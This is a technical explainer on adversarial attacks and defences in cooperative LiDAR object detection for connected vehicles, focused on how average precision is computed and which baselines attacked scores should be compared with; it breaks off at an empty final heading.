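# Measuring adversarial attacks and defences on cooperative object detection

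## What is attacked and defended when several agents share detection?

Cooperative object detection lets vehicles, roadside units or robots pool information from their sensors, so that each can detect objects it could not detect alone. It is part of cooperative perception (many papers write "collaborative perception"), which also covers tasks such as tracking. The usual sensor is LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. A truck blocks the laser light, and distant objects return few points. A second scanner elsewhere helps with both problems. In the simulated intersections of *V2X-Sim* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a single agent's scanner recorded about 184 points per labelled object on average, while several agents together recorded about 876.

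In an example street scene, the ego (the vehicle whose detections count) drives towards a crossing. A pedestrian is about to step out from behind a truck at the kerb, but the ego's scanner reaches only the truck. An oncoming car with a clear view of the pedestrian shares its data as an honest collaborator. A third car also shares data, but it is a malicious collaborator, controlled by an attacker. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same danger, that an obstacle hides a crossing pedestrian from a vehicle that has only its own sensors.

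### What the agents send, and what a malicious one can change

Systems differ in how far each agent processes its data before sending it. In early fusion, the agents send raw point clouds, and the ego converts all the points to its own coordinates and runs one detector on them. In intermediate fusion, each agent runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting feature map, a grid laid over the ground in which every cell holds a list of numbers. The ego merges the grids and then detects objects. In late fusion, each agent runs its own detector and sends only boxes with confidence scores. The ego combines the lists of boxes, usually by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and drops the others.

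Sharing raw data (early fusion) keeps the most information but needs the most bandwidth, while sharing boxes (late fusion) needs the least. Late fusion is not always the least accurate of the three, although a survey by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Collaborative Perception in Autonomous Driving*, says it is. It beat early fusion when Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *V2X-Real*, let two roadside units cooperate. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *OPV2V*, scored PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector, by average precision (AP), a summary of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. At the stricter of their two settings, it reached 0.602 without sharing, 0.781 with late fusion, 0.800 with early fusion and 0.815 with intermediate fusion. In V2X-Sim, late fusion did worse than no sharing (0.440 against 0.499 with vehicles only) because it brought in other vehicles' false detections.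 Most attack research concerns intermediate fusion, which offers a workable compromise between accuracy and bandwidth.

None of these schemes becomes safe because its messages carry valid signatures. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The malicious collaborator is a legitimate member of the network and falsifies its data before signing, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, point out. What it can falsify depends on the fusion type:

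- Under early fusion it can add, move or delete points. The result must still look like a real scan, with plausible point density, laser angles and shadows behind objects, or a simple check will catch it.
- Under intermediate fusion it can change the numbers in its feature map. A person cannot read these numbers, so a small change is hard to spot. But the change has to survive the ego's merging step, where features from honest agents compete with it.
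- Under late fusion it can write any box it likes. Zhang and colleagues thought this so easy that they left it out of their experiments.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker cannot break the encryption or alter other agents' messages, and that some honest vehicles are present. They often assume it has a copy of the detection network, since a car that takes part in intermediate fusion normally has the same network on board. The attacker also has little time, because agents share data ten to twenty times a second and it must finish its false message before it has seen what the others recorded at the same moment. If cars have different sensors and networks, the ego vehicle may have to translate incoming features into its own format, which can weaken an attack that worked on identical cars.

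### What attacks aim at

The earliest attack on shared feature maps, in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), aimed to make the ego's output as wrong as possible everywhere. It caused invented objects, lost objects and badly placed boxes, without targeting any one type of error. With a single attacker, its effect weakened as more honest agents joined.

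Later attacks aim to cause specific errors. Spoofing makes the ego detect an object that is absent, such as a stopped car in its empty lane. Removal makes it miss an object that is present, such as the pedestrian in the street scene. Pose shift leaves the object in the ego's output but moves or turns it. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied shifts of up to about half a metre in each frame (one time step of sensor data). Repeated over many frames, such shifts can make a neighbouring car appear to drift into the ego's lane.

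Attacks can also delay detection. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make the output wrong, from attacks on availability, which make it late. It attacks availability by flooding the ego agent with candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. A defence that inspects finished detections can't prevent this delay because it can only start after suppression ends.

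### How defences work

Adversarial training teaches the detector to resist attacked messages by including them in its training. Tu and colleagues found this almost perfect against an attack known in advance, but Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, object that it generalises poorly and needs a lot of computation. Robust merging changes the fusion step so that no single message can dominate the result. Consensus methods such as ROBOSAC try subgroups of collaborators until one agrees, and exclude the agents outside it. Anomaly detection looks for data that conflict with other evidence. In CAD, for example, the defence of Zhang, Jin and colleagues, vehicles exchange maps that mark the ground as free, occupied or unknown, and a car detected on ground marked as free raises an alarm. Trust scores, as in MATE and LUCIA, rate each collaborator by how well its data fit the rest,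 and some systems give less weight to low-scoring collaborators.

The last three families rely largely on the assumption that an agent which disagrees with the others is probably at fault. This assumption is hard to apply in the street scene, where only the oncoming car sees the pedestrian. If the malicious car reports empty ground there, the ego has two conflicting reports and no view of its own. A consistency check can then detect that one of the reports is wrong, but cannot identify which.

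An attacker can also produce the disagreement without sending any data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed physical objects that a LiDAR detector finds from some angles and misses from others. An honest car at an angle where the detector misses the object reports nothing there, contradicts its neighbours, and loses their trust. The ego's view may also be unreliable, because an attacker could corrupt its sensor with injected laser signals. Yu and colleagues therefore compare each frame with the last one that passed the check instead of with the ego's view, but their method assumes that the first frame is correct.

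### Counting right and wrong detections

To score any of this, researchers compare the ego's boxes with true boxes, which human annotators or a simulator supply. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area or volume that both boxes share) ÷ (area or volume that the two cover together)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the honest car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, seen from above. If the ego places it half a metre to one side, the boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. An error of a full metre lowers the IoU to 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33.

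A threshold turns this number into a verdict. A predicted box that matches a true one with at least the required IoU is a true positive. A predicted box without such a match is a false positive, and a true object that no prediction matches is a false negative. Precision is the share of the ego's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

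Suppose the scene contains four objects for the ego to detect: the truck, the two collaborators' cars and the pedestrian. The counts below assume a threshold of 0.5 and no errors except the ones named.

| Situation | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego alone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Honest sharing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spoofing: one ghost car | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
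| Removal of the pedestrian | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Honest car shifted by 0.5 m | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest car shifted by 1 m | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Spoofing lowers precision and removal lowers recall. At this threshold, shifting a car's detection by half a metre affects neither metric, while shifting it by one metre counts as both a false detection and a missed car. If the pedestrian is removed, the ego vehicle misses them, just as it would have without any collaborators.

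All these counts describe the ego's final output. An end-to-end detection metric scores this output, which is the set of boxes that remain after sharing, attack, defence and fusion. A score for one component can be quite different. If a defence excludes both collaborators, it catches every attacker, but the ego loses its only view of the pedestrian and recall falls to 0.75. A defence can also miss the malicious car without lowering the end-to-end score, if fusion suppresses the false data. Some papers use "end-to-end" differently. Zhang, Zhang and Mao extend it to the driving decisions that follow detection, and *CP-FREEZER* uses it for the running time of the whole perception pipeline.

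### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. One of them, OPV2V, was generated in the driving simulator CARLA and has 73 scenes, 11,464 frames and 232,913 labelled vehicles, with two to seven connected vehicles in each frame. For testing, Xu and colleagues fix one vehicle as the ego and score detections up to 140 metres ahead of and behind it and 40 metres to each side. A vehicle counts as a true object if at least one laser point from any connected vehicle hits it. A car that the ego cannot see therefore counts as a miss when the ego works alone, which makes the benefit of sharing measurable. In attack experiments, this rule also penalises a defence that rightly excludes a malicious car if the defence then misses an object that only that car saw.

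V2X-Sim also uses CARLA. It has 100 scenes and 10,000 frames, all at intersections, with two to five vehicles and a roadside unit. V2X-Real was recorded on real streets with two vehicles and two roadside units. It has about 33,000 LiDAR frames and more than 1.2 million boxes. Simulated datasets are still growing, and *SimBEV2X* (2026) has 258 scenes with up to eight vehicles and four roadside units.

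OPV2V labels only vehicles. V2X-Sim also labels pedestrians, but its detection benchmark scores only vehicles. An attack that erased the pedestrian from the street scene would therefore change neither score. V2X-Real scores pedestrians, and it uses IoU thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 because its boxes range from under half a metre to more than 20 metres. Pedestrians are hard to detect even without an attack, so an attack can lower their AP only a little. With a vehicle as the ego and a threshold of 0.5, AP for pedestrians was 0.131 without sharing and 0.186 with the best fusion method, while AP for cars rose from 0.359 to 0.603.

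### Four things to measure

Detection scores don't show whether a defence identified the right agent, so researchers also measure the share of attacks it flags and the share of honest cases it wrongly flags.

Processing time needs its own measure, separate from accuracy, because a correct box around the pedestrian is of little use if it arrives after the ego has passed the truck. *CP-FREEZER* counts an attack as successful when the ego takes more than 1.5 seconds to process a frame, and its attack increased the ego's processing time more than ninetyfold. The attacker also has limited time, so Wang, Liu and colleagues report the time needed to craft each false message, along with AP, recall, the rate of successful removals and the number of false positives per frame.

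Driving outcomes come last, and include hard braking for a ghost car or a collision with a pedestrian the ego vehicle never detected. Measuring them directly requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on what it perceives and its actions change what happens next. Recorded frames are not enough, because the ego vehicle follows the same recorded path whatever it detects.

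## How is average precision computed, and why at overlaps of 0.5 and 0.7?

Precision and recall are calculated for a fixed set of boxes. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and only boxes that reach a chosen cut-off are included in the set. A lower cut-off lets in more true objects but also more false ones. Average precision (AP) avoids having to choose a cut-off by combining the results from all possible cut-offs into one number.

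### From ranked boxes to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the ego's detections from most to least confident.
2. Go down the list and compare each box with the true objects that no earlier box has claimed. If the IoU reaches the threshold, the box is correct and claims the object. Otherwise it is false.
3. After each box, work out precision and recall for the list so far.
4. Plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve.

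AP@0.5 is the result with an IoU threshold of 0.5, and AP@0.7 the result with 0.7. Many papers multiply both by 100.

Suppose the ego vehicle at the crossing has help from honest collaborators and returns five boxes for the four true objects. It also mistakes a hedge for a car.

| Rank | Detection | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 0.95 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
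| 2 | Oncoming car | 0.90 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Third car | 0.85 | correct | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Hedge | 0.60 | false | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Pedestrian | 0.50 | correct | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Precision drops at every false box and recovers afterwards, so the curve zigzags. The usual remedy is interpolation, which gives each recall level the best precision at that level or any higher one:

p_interp(r) = highest precision at any recall ≥ r

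AP = sum, over the correct boxes, of (gain in recall) × p_interp

Each correct box adds 0.25 to recall, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.80) = 0.95.

If the malicious collaborator adds a ghost car with the lowest confidence of all, AP stays at 0.95, because the ego's four correct boxes all rank above it. If the ghost has the highest confidence, precision at the four correct boxes becomes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6. Interpolation raises the first two values to 3/4, and AP is 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.73. This difference in AP comes from the ghost's rank and can occur even if the ghost is in the same place in both cases.

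If a removal attack hides any one of the top three objects, the remaining sequence is correct, correct, false, correct. AP is then 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75), or about 0.69, whether the missing object is the truck or one of the cars. Losing the pedestrian leaves an AP of 0.75, a smaller drop, because the pedestrian ranked lowest. If the pedestrian had ranked first, losing it would have lowered AP as much as losing the truck. Benchmarks with several classes usually compute AP for each class and average the results as mean average precision (mAP). This keeps a large number of cars from outweighing a few pedestrians, but within a class, a distant parked car still counts as much as a car in the ego's lane.

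The rule that each object accepts only one box goes back to the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs that was held yearly until 2012. Under its rules, five boxes on one object count as one correct detection and four false ones (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*). The rule matters more when agents cooperate. *CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the ego can report the same object twice when messages arrive late and agents misjudge their positions relative to each other. An honest car with a poor position estimate can therefore produce the same false positives as a spoofing attack, and AP does not distinguish between the two.

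Matching goes in order of confidence, so a badly placed box can match an object as long as its overlap clears the threshold. A better-placed but less confident box then counts as a false positive. Some algorithms instead minimise the total distance over all pairs, and some rules let several boxes match the same object (Hoss, 2023, *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*). But confidence order remains common, and the new roadside dataset *RESOLVE* (2026) uses it.

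### How the curve becomes an area

Until 2009 the VOC organisers computed average precision by averaging the interpolated precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). Everingham and colleagues explain that they used every data point from 2010 because eleven samples were too crude to tell methods apart at low AP.

In the crossing example the two rules almost agree, at 0.945 and 0.95. They differ more when a detector does badly. If an ego finds only one of a hundred objects, with no false box ranked above it, the full area is 0.01. The older eleven-point rule gives 1/11, or 0.09, because precision at recall 0 is still perfect. A strong attack pushes AP into this range, where the eleven-point rule can overstate it by a factor of about nine.

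*CooTest* (2024), which tests cooperative systems automatically, still uses the older rule, averaging precision over a fixed set of recall levels. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.core.evaluation.mean_ap*, part of a widely used detection library, offers both rules in one function, and the caller picks one by changing a single word.

Some cooperative datasets also cut off part of the precision-recall curve. *SimBEV2X* removes all points with precision below 10% to reduce noise, and the *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (2024) counts only the part where precision and recall both exceed 0.1. This hardly matters on clean data, but an attack that adds many confident ghost boxes can keep precision below 10% throughout, and AP is then zero even if the ego still finds every real object. *SimBEV2X* also limits the number of boxes a model may submit for each class. If the limit keeps the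 most confident boxes, confident ghosts can displace correct ones before scoring.

### One ranking for the whole test, or one for each frame

The first step of the algorithm does not specify whether to rank the detections from all of a test set's thousands of frames together. This choice can change AP by more than many attacks do.

Xu and colleagues released the OpenCOOD toolkit with OPV2V, and many later methods build on it. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCOOD*, describes an option called `global_sort_detections`, which sorts all detections by confidence in a single list. According to the README, this is the mainstream method, but it makes the score more tolerant of false positives, and the OPV2V paper does not use it. The published OPV2V scores therefore come from the less common method. Li and colleagues pool detections across the whole test set, as was done for two earlier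 methods they compare with theirs, and they caution that the two protocols can give different values.

Suppose every frame in a long test returns the same five results as the crossing example. A single ranking across all frames puts all the trucks and cars first, then all the hedges, then all the pedestrians, and AP is still 0.95. If the toolkit instead ranks each frame separately and joins the lists end to end, each frame adds four correct boxes and one false one. Precision then settles near 0.80 at every recall level, so AP drops to about 0.80.

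| What the ego returns in each frame | AP, single ranking | AP, frame lists joined |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct boxes and the hedge | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The same plus a ghost with the lowest confidence | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The same plus a ghost with the highest confidence | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| One of the top three objects missing | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian missing | 0.75 | 0.56 |

If the detections from each frame are joined without re-sorting them by confidence, AP is roughly precision times recall, and confidence scores hardly matter. One low-confidence false detection in every frame then lowers AP by 0.13, but it doesn't lower AP at all if all detections are ranked together by confidence. Two papers could therefore test the same spoofing attack on the same detector and reach different conclusions about whether it did any harm.

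When detections from several scenes are joined into one list without being sorted by confidence, the order of the scenes can affect the result. *SceneScript* (2024) demonstrates this with a model that reconstructs rooms and reports objects as present or absent, with no confidence to sort by. Identical detections scored lower without sorting across scenes, and shuffling the order of ten scenes changed the precision-recall curve. In an attack study that joins lists this way, ghosts in the first frames of a test can count differently from ghosts in the last.

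Neither protocol is wrong, but a clean score from one cannot be fairly compared with an attacked score from the other. A single ranking relies on a confidence of 0.6 meaning the same thing in every frame, which is doubtful when an attacker is raising confidences in some of them. Joined lists avoid this assumption but discard most of the information that confidence could provide.

### Ground area or volume

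IoU can compare areas seen from above (bird's-eye view) or full volumes. *Comparative study of 3D object detection frameworks based on LiDAR data* (2022) describes the volume version, usually called 3D AP, which also accounts for an object's height and vertical position. *CooTest* computes overlap in the bird's-eye view.

AP measured from above and 3D AP agree when a car's box is only displaced along the ground, but 3D AP is stricter when the height is wrong as well. Suppose a car is 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and its predicted box is half a metre to one side and 20 centimetres too high. From above, the IoU is 0.60. In volume, the boxes share 7.8 cubic metres and together cover 16.2, so the IoU is 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, the detection is correct from above, but in 3D it counts as both a false positive and a miss. The 20 centimetres would hardly matter to a driver,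 so the view from above is the more relevant measure for cars on a flat road. It would miss an attack that lifts a box off the road, but such an attack has no obvious use.

### What a threshold lets through

How far off may a box be and still count? Take two equal boxes of length L and slide one of them lengthwise by a distance d. They share a length of L − d and together cover L + d, and the width cancels out:

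IoU = (L − d) ÷ (L + d)

Solving for d at a threshold t gives the largest error that still passes:

d = L × (1 − t) ÷ (1 + t)

At an overlap of 0.5 this is a third of the box's length, and at 0.7 it is about 18%. The same formula holds for a sideways shift, with width in place of length. The following table uses typical sizes and gives the errors in metres.

| Object (length × width) | Lengthwise, at 0.5 | Lengthwise, at 0.7 | Sideways, at 0.5 | Sideways, at 0.7 |
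|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (4 m × 2 m) | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Truck (12 m × 2.5 m) | 4.00 | 2.12 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Pedestrian (0.5 m × 0.5 m) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

A fixed overlap threshold allows larger position errors for larger objects. AP@0.5 counts a truck as correctly detected even when its tail is four metres from the predicted position, which is a large error for a car braking behind it. It counts a pedestrian detection as wrong when the position is off by 20 centimetres, though that error would rarely change what the vehicle should do. Some benchmarks therefore lower the threshold for small objects.

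A car's box shifted half a metre sideways has an IoU of 0.60, so it passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.7. A pose-shift attack of that size therefore lowers AP@0.7 but not AP@0.5. Errors can also combine to push a box below the 0.7 threshold. A box shifted half a metre lengthwise passes (IoU 0.78), as does one shifted 0.3 metres sideways (0.74), but a box with both shifts has an IoU of 0.59 and fails.

IoU can miss errors that matter for driving. A box turned by 180 degrees overlaps the original perfectly, so a detection can score as flawless even when the ego believes an approaching car is driving away. Detectors often confuse front and rear, and Li and colleagues had to build a correction for this into their method. AP does not penalise the flip, though some single-vehicle benchmarks report a separate score for orientation alongside it.

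AP can also penalise a detection that is useful for driving. Hoss describes a perception system that detects only the rear end of a truck, and for a vehicle driving behind it, that is the part that matters. But if the box covers only the last 4 metres of a 12-metre truck, its IoU with the true box is 0.33, so the detection counts as a false positive and the truck as missed.

### Where 0.5 and 0.7 come from

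The threshold of 0.5 comes from PASCAL VOC. The organisers set it low to allow for inaccuracy in boxes that people had drawn by hand. They gave the example of a person with arms and legs spread, for whom the right box is partly subjective. This reason is unrelated to driving and hardly applies to OPV2V, whose simulated boxes are exact.

An IoU threshold that is lenient for flat boxes in a photograph is also a little less lenient for three-dimensional boxes. If two equal boxes are offset by a tenth of their size along every axis, their IoU is 0.68 in two dimensions and 0.57 in three.

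KITTI, a benchmark recorded from a car and published in 2012, raised the required overlap to 0.7 for cars and kept it at 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Research on single-vehicle LiDAR detectors came to use these thresholds, and research on cooperative detection adopted both for cars.

COCO, another photograph benchmark, avoids relying on a single arbitrary threshold by averaging AP over ten, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Code libraries such as EasyCV report this average as their main score. A car shifted half a metre sideways would pass at three of the ten thresholds, so it would earn partial credit in the COCO average. Cooperative benchmarks mostly don't use this average, although Llerena (2025), in *Noise Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, notes that several researchers have questioned both the choice of threshold and the use of IoU at all.

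nuScenes, a large driving dataset, dropped IoU for matching. It accepts a box if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The TUMTraf dataset and *SimBEV2X* use the same four limits, and *RESOLVE* also matches by centre distance. The tolerance is then equal for all objects, which cures the severity towards pedestrians but creates a new problem at the loose end. At the 4-metre limit, a pedestrian whom the ego places on the pavement still counts as found when they are in fact standing three metres away, in the road. And the half-detected truck fails at most limits here too, since its centre is 4 metres off.

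Cooperative benchmarks thus have no single convention:

- OPV2V uses 0.5 and 0.7, though the results table in OpenCOOD's *Benchmark* shows only 0.7.
- *CoopDETR* (2025), a recent fusion method, adds 0.3 on OPV2V and on V2XSet, a simulated dataset that also includes roadside units.
- *CooTest* requires an overlap of 50% for cars and cites convention as the reason.
- The page for DAIR-V2X, a real dataset of vehicles and roadside sensors, Tsinghua AIR's *Vehicle-Infrastructure Collaborative 3D Object Detection Benchmark*, asks for "PASCAL criteria" and grades objects as easy, moderate or hard. The easy grade admits only fully visible objects, which are the ones that need cooperation least.

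### How much the choice matters

OpenCOOD's README lists AP on V2XSet at both thresholds for ten systems, first with perfect data and then with noisy agent positions and delayed messages. With perfect data, early fusion ranks seventh at 0.5 (0.819) and second at 0.7 (0.710). Where2comm, an intermediate fusion method that sends only selected features, ranks second at 0.5 and eighth at 0.7.

Under noise, whether sharing helps depends on the overlap threshold. At 0.5, early fusion scores 0.720, well above the 0.606 of an ego that works alone. At 0.7, it scores 0.384, slightly below the lone ego's 0.402. The ego can still detect a car from the noisy data, but it places the car too imprecisely to pass at 0.7. The scores at 0.5 are therefore more useful for judging whether the ego will notice a hidden car, and those at 0.7 for judging whether it can tell which lane the car is in.

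AP@0.7 is not always more sensitive than AP@0.5. Li and colleagues tested a system that first corrects positions and then compensates for delay, using V2V4Real, a dataset recorded on real roads. Adding position errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees lowered AP@0.5 from 0.732 to 0.607, a loss of 0.125, but AP@0.7 only from 0.439 to 0.374, a loss of 0.065. Probably many boxes were already too loose for the stricter threshold before the errors were added, so there were fewer correct ones left to lose. A study that reports only one threshold can therefore understate the harm, whichever threshold it uses, depending on how good the detector was to begin with. Both scores can be computed from the same boxes, so reporting both requires no extra detection runs.

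### Why researchers keep using it

The usual reason for reporting AP at fixed thresholds is that it makes results comparable. Papers on fusion report it on clean data, so a paper on attacks that reports it too can show how far the score falls from a familiar level. This is a good reason if the papers calculate AP the same way, but the name "AP@0.7" doesn't specify the ranking, the interpolation, whether overlap is measured by area or volume, or the region in which objects count. OpenCOOD's README asks authors to pick a consistent method for a fair comparison, which suggests that not all of them had. Small differences in AP can also arise by chance. Everingham and colleagues resampled the VOC test data to check whether a winner and a runner-up differed, and a paper that claims an attack or a defence moved AP by one point should report a similar check.

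Shared code is another strong practical reason to use AP. OpenCOOD reads several datasets, includes more than half a dozen fusion methods and prints AP at the end, so a researcher who adds an attack gets the metric without extra work. But a researcher who keeps the default sorting option is also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how much a low-confidence ghost detection affects the score.

AP also needs no planner, the software that decides how the vehicle moves. Planners differ, so a score that depends on one reflects the planner as much as the detector. Hoss cites work by Schreier and colleagues in which metrics based on true and false positives, without any planner, still predicted driving performance best. This supports keeping the older metrics, but it doesn't establish that they work for attacks. A metric can track driving performance well across ordinary detectors, whose errors are roughly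 random, and stop tracking it when an adversary chooses the errors. An attacker has good reason to look for errors that barely lower AP but seriously affect driving.

AP does not depend on choosing a single confidence cut-off. The VOC organisers valued it because it showed the trade-off between false positives and false negatives without anyone having to decide how much each matters. That was sensible for a contest between photograph classifiers, but a vehicle's software must treat each box as real or not, and the two kinds of error have different consequences.

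AP still needs an arbitrary IoU threshold, and it averages over confidence cut-offs that no vehicle would use. In the crossing example, a planner that accepts boxes with a confidence above 0.7 gets the truck and the two cars but misses the pedestrian. With a cut-off of 0.55, it also gets the hedge but still misses the pedestrian. It gets the pedestrian only if the cut-off is below 0.5, and then it gets the hedge too. AP is 0.95 whichever of these cut-offs the planner uses.

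## What must average precision under attack be compared with?

An AP under attack means little on its own. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports an AP@0.5 of 39.7 out of 100 for a cooperative detector under attack on one scene of V2X-Sim. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 36.4 for a different detector under attack on other scenes of the same dataset. These scores are close, but with honest collaborators the two detectors had scored 81.3 and 61.8, so the first lost 41.6 points and the second 25.5.

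The scores being compared should come from the same experiment. When Li and colleagues ran a second test on the same scene, the undefended score under attack was 44.2 instead of 39.7. Comparing the attacked score from one test with the defended score from the other would therefore misstate the defence's effect by 4.5 points.

### Five reference conditions

Each condition below changes one thing about the crossing from the earlier sections, where an oncoming car is honest and a third car is malicious.

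| Condition | What happens at the crossing | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | Both other cars send true data | The best that cooperation offers |
| Ego-only | The ego ignores both cars | What the ego can reach unaided |
| Attacker silenced | The oncoming car sends true data, the third car sends nothing | The loss of the third car's honest data |
| Random noise | The third car adds random changes as large as the attack's | Harm from the size of the changes, without any design |
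| Defence on, no attack | Both cars are honest, but the ego still checks them | The price of the defence |

The all-honest score is a slightly unfair target for a defence, because no defence can make a malicious agent share its data. Zhao and colleagues therefore add an "oracle", an imaginary defender that knows which agents are malicious and excludes only those. The oracle's score is a more realistic target for a defence that works by exclusion. With one malicious agent among three collaborators, the oracle scored 59.76 on V2X-Sim, against 61.82 when all agents were honest.

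### Below the ego-only score, sharing does harm

The ego can always ignore every message and score its ego-only AP. If its AP under attack is lower than that, it would do better alone. In the first test by Li and colleagues, the ego scored 63.5 alone but 39.7 with five collaborators, one of them malicious. That is a loss of 23.8 points, even though the honest collaborators were still sending true data.

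To push average precision below the ego-only level, an attacker has to spoil detections that the ego could have made alone, or add false ones. Intermediate fusion allows both, because false numbers in the merged feature map can outweigh the ego's own. Hiding objects that only the collaborators can see, such as the pedestrian at the crossing, is not enough to bring average precision below that level.

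Li and colleagues call the ego-only score the "lower bound", as do Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *GCP*, a paper on another defence. The name suits a good defence, which should never do worse than this score. It is misleading for an attack because, as Tao and colleagues warn, an attacked system can drop far below single-agent perception.

Whether sharing becomes harmful can depend on how large a change the attacker may make. Zhao and colleagues limited the change to each number in the malicious feature map to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and the undefended scores on V2X-Sim were 53.30, 36.36 and 22.40 respectively. When all three collaborators were malicious, the oracle excluded them all, so its score of 49.56 is the ego-only score. On average, undefended cooperation therefore scored higher than the ego alone at a limit of 0.05, but lower at 0.1 and 0.2.

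### Recovery and retained benefit

Two formulas turn these scores into a verdict on a defence. "Clean" stands for the undefended score with all agents honest.

recovery = (defended − attacked) ÷ (clean − attacked)

retained benefit = (defended − ego-only) ÷ (clean − ego-only)

Recovery is the share of the damage that the defence undoes. Retained benefit is the share of cooperation's advantage that survives. They can differ a great deal, as the results for ROBOSAC, the defence that Li and colleagues proposed, make clear. In this test ROBOSAC looked for three collaborators that agreed with the ego, and it fell back on the ego alone if it found no such group within a set number of attempts. With up to seven attempts it scored 77.3, which gives:

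recovery = (77.3 − 39.7) ÷ (81.3 − 39.7) = 37.6 ÷ 41.6 = 0.90

retained benefit = (77.3 − 63.5) ÷ (81.3 − 63.5) = 13.8 ÷ 17.8 = 0.78

The AP values in the following table are those of Li and colleagues, and the percentages follow from the formulas.

| Condition | AP@0.5 | Recovery | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five collaborators honest | 81.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Three honest collaborators | 78.0 | 92% | 81% |
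| ROBOSAC, up to 7 attempts | 77.3 | 90% | 78% |
| ROBOSAC, up to 5 attempts | 76.6 | 89% | 74% |
| ROBOSAC, up to 3 attempts | 74.8 | 84% | 63% |
| ROBOSAC, 1 attempt | 69.8 | 72% | 35% |
| Ego-only | 63.5 | 57% | 0% |
| Attacked, no defence | 39.7 | 0% | −134% |

In the ego-only row, a "defence" that discards every message, honest or not, recovers 57% of the damage. A paper that reported only recovery could present this as a respectable result, although no cooperation is left. Similarly, ROBOSAC with a single attempt recovers 72% of the damage but keeps only about a third of the benefit of cooperation.

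Both formulas use the gap between the clean and the defended score. Recovery divides this gap by 41.6 points and retained benefit divides it by 17.8, so each lost point lowers retained benefit 2.3 times as much as it lowers recovery. Recovery also makes a defence look better when the attack does more damage to the undefended system, even if the defended score stays the same. If the attack had lowered the undefended score to 20, the same defended score of 77.3 would give a recovery of 93%, while the retained benefit would still be 78%.

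The table also shows where ROBOSAC loses points. With seven attempts it scores 4.0 points below the clean score, and 3.3 of those are lost because it uses three collaborators instead of five. With one attempt, the ego seems to lose points mostly by working alone, not by letting attacks through. Li and colleagues report that a single attempt found three honest collaborators in 45% of frames. If those frames scored 78.0 and the rest 63.5, the average would be 70.0, very near the measured 69.8. This is only a rough check, because AP is not an average over frames.

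Sometimes only one of the formulas is usable. In their second test, Li and colleagues trained a detector against one kind of attack and then attacked it with another. It scored 75.6 against the familiar attack and 43.2 against the unfamiliar one. They give no undefended score for the unfamiliar attack, so recovery can't be calculated for it. Retained benefit can be, because the ego alone scored 64.1 in that test and honest cooperation scored 81.8. The detector retained 65% of the benefit against the familiar attack and −118% against the unfamiliar one, where it would have done better with no collaborators. ROBOSAC retained 78% against the familiar attack and 59% against the unfamiliar one.

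Retained benefit also has a weakness, which appears when there is little benefit to retain. Each scene in DAIR-V2X has only one vehicle and one roadside unit, so when the roadside unit is malicious, a perfect defence leaves the ego alone and the best possible retained benefit is zero. At the middle of three attack strengths, MADE scored 59.15 there, compared with 36.55 without a defence, 59.43 for the ego alone and 64.97 for honest cooperation. Its recovery is 80% and its retained benefit is −5%. Both figures are correct, but neither makes it clear that MADE did almost exactly what it should, which was to exclude the only collaborator. Comparing its score with the oracle score does. Cooperation also adds only 5.5 points of AP on this dataset, so a one-point change in AP moves retained benefit by 18 percentage points.

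### What silence and noise reveal

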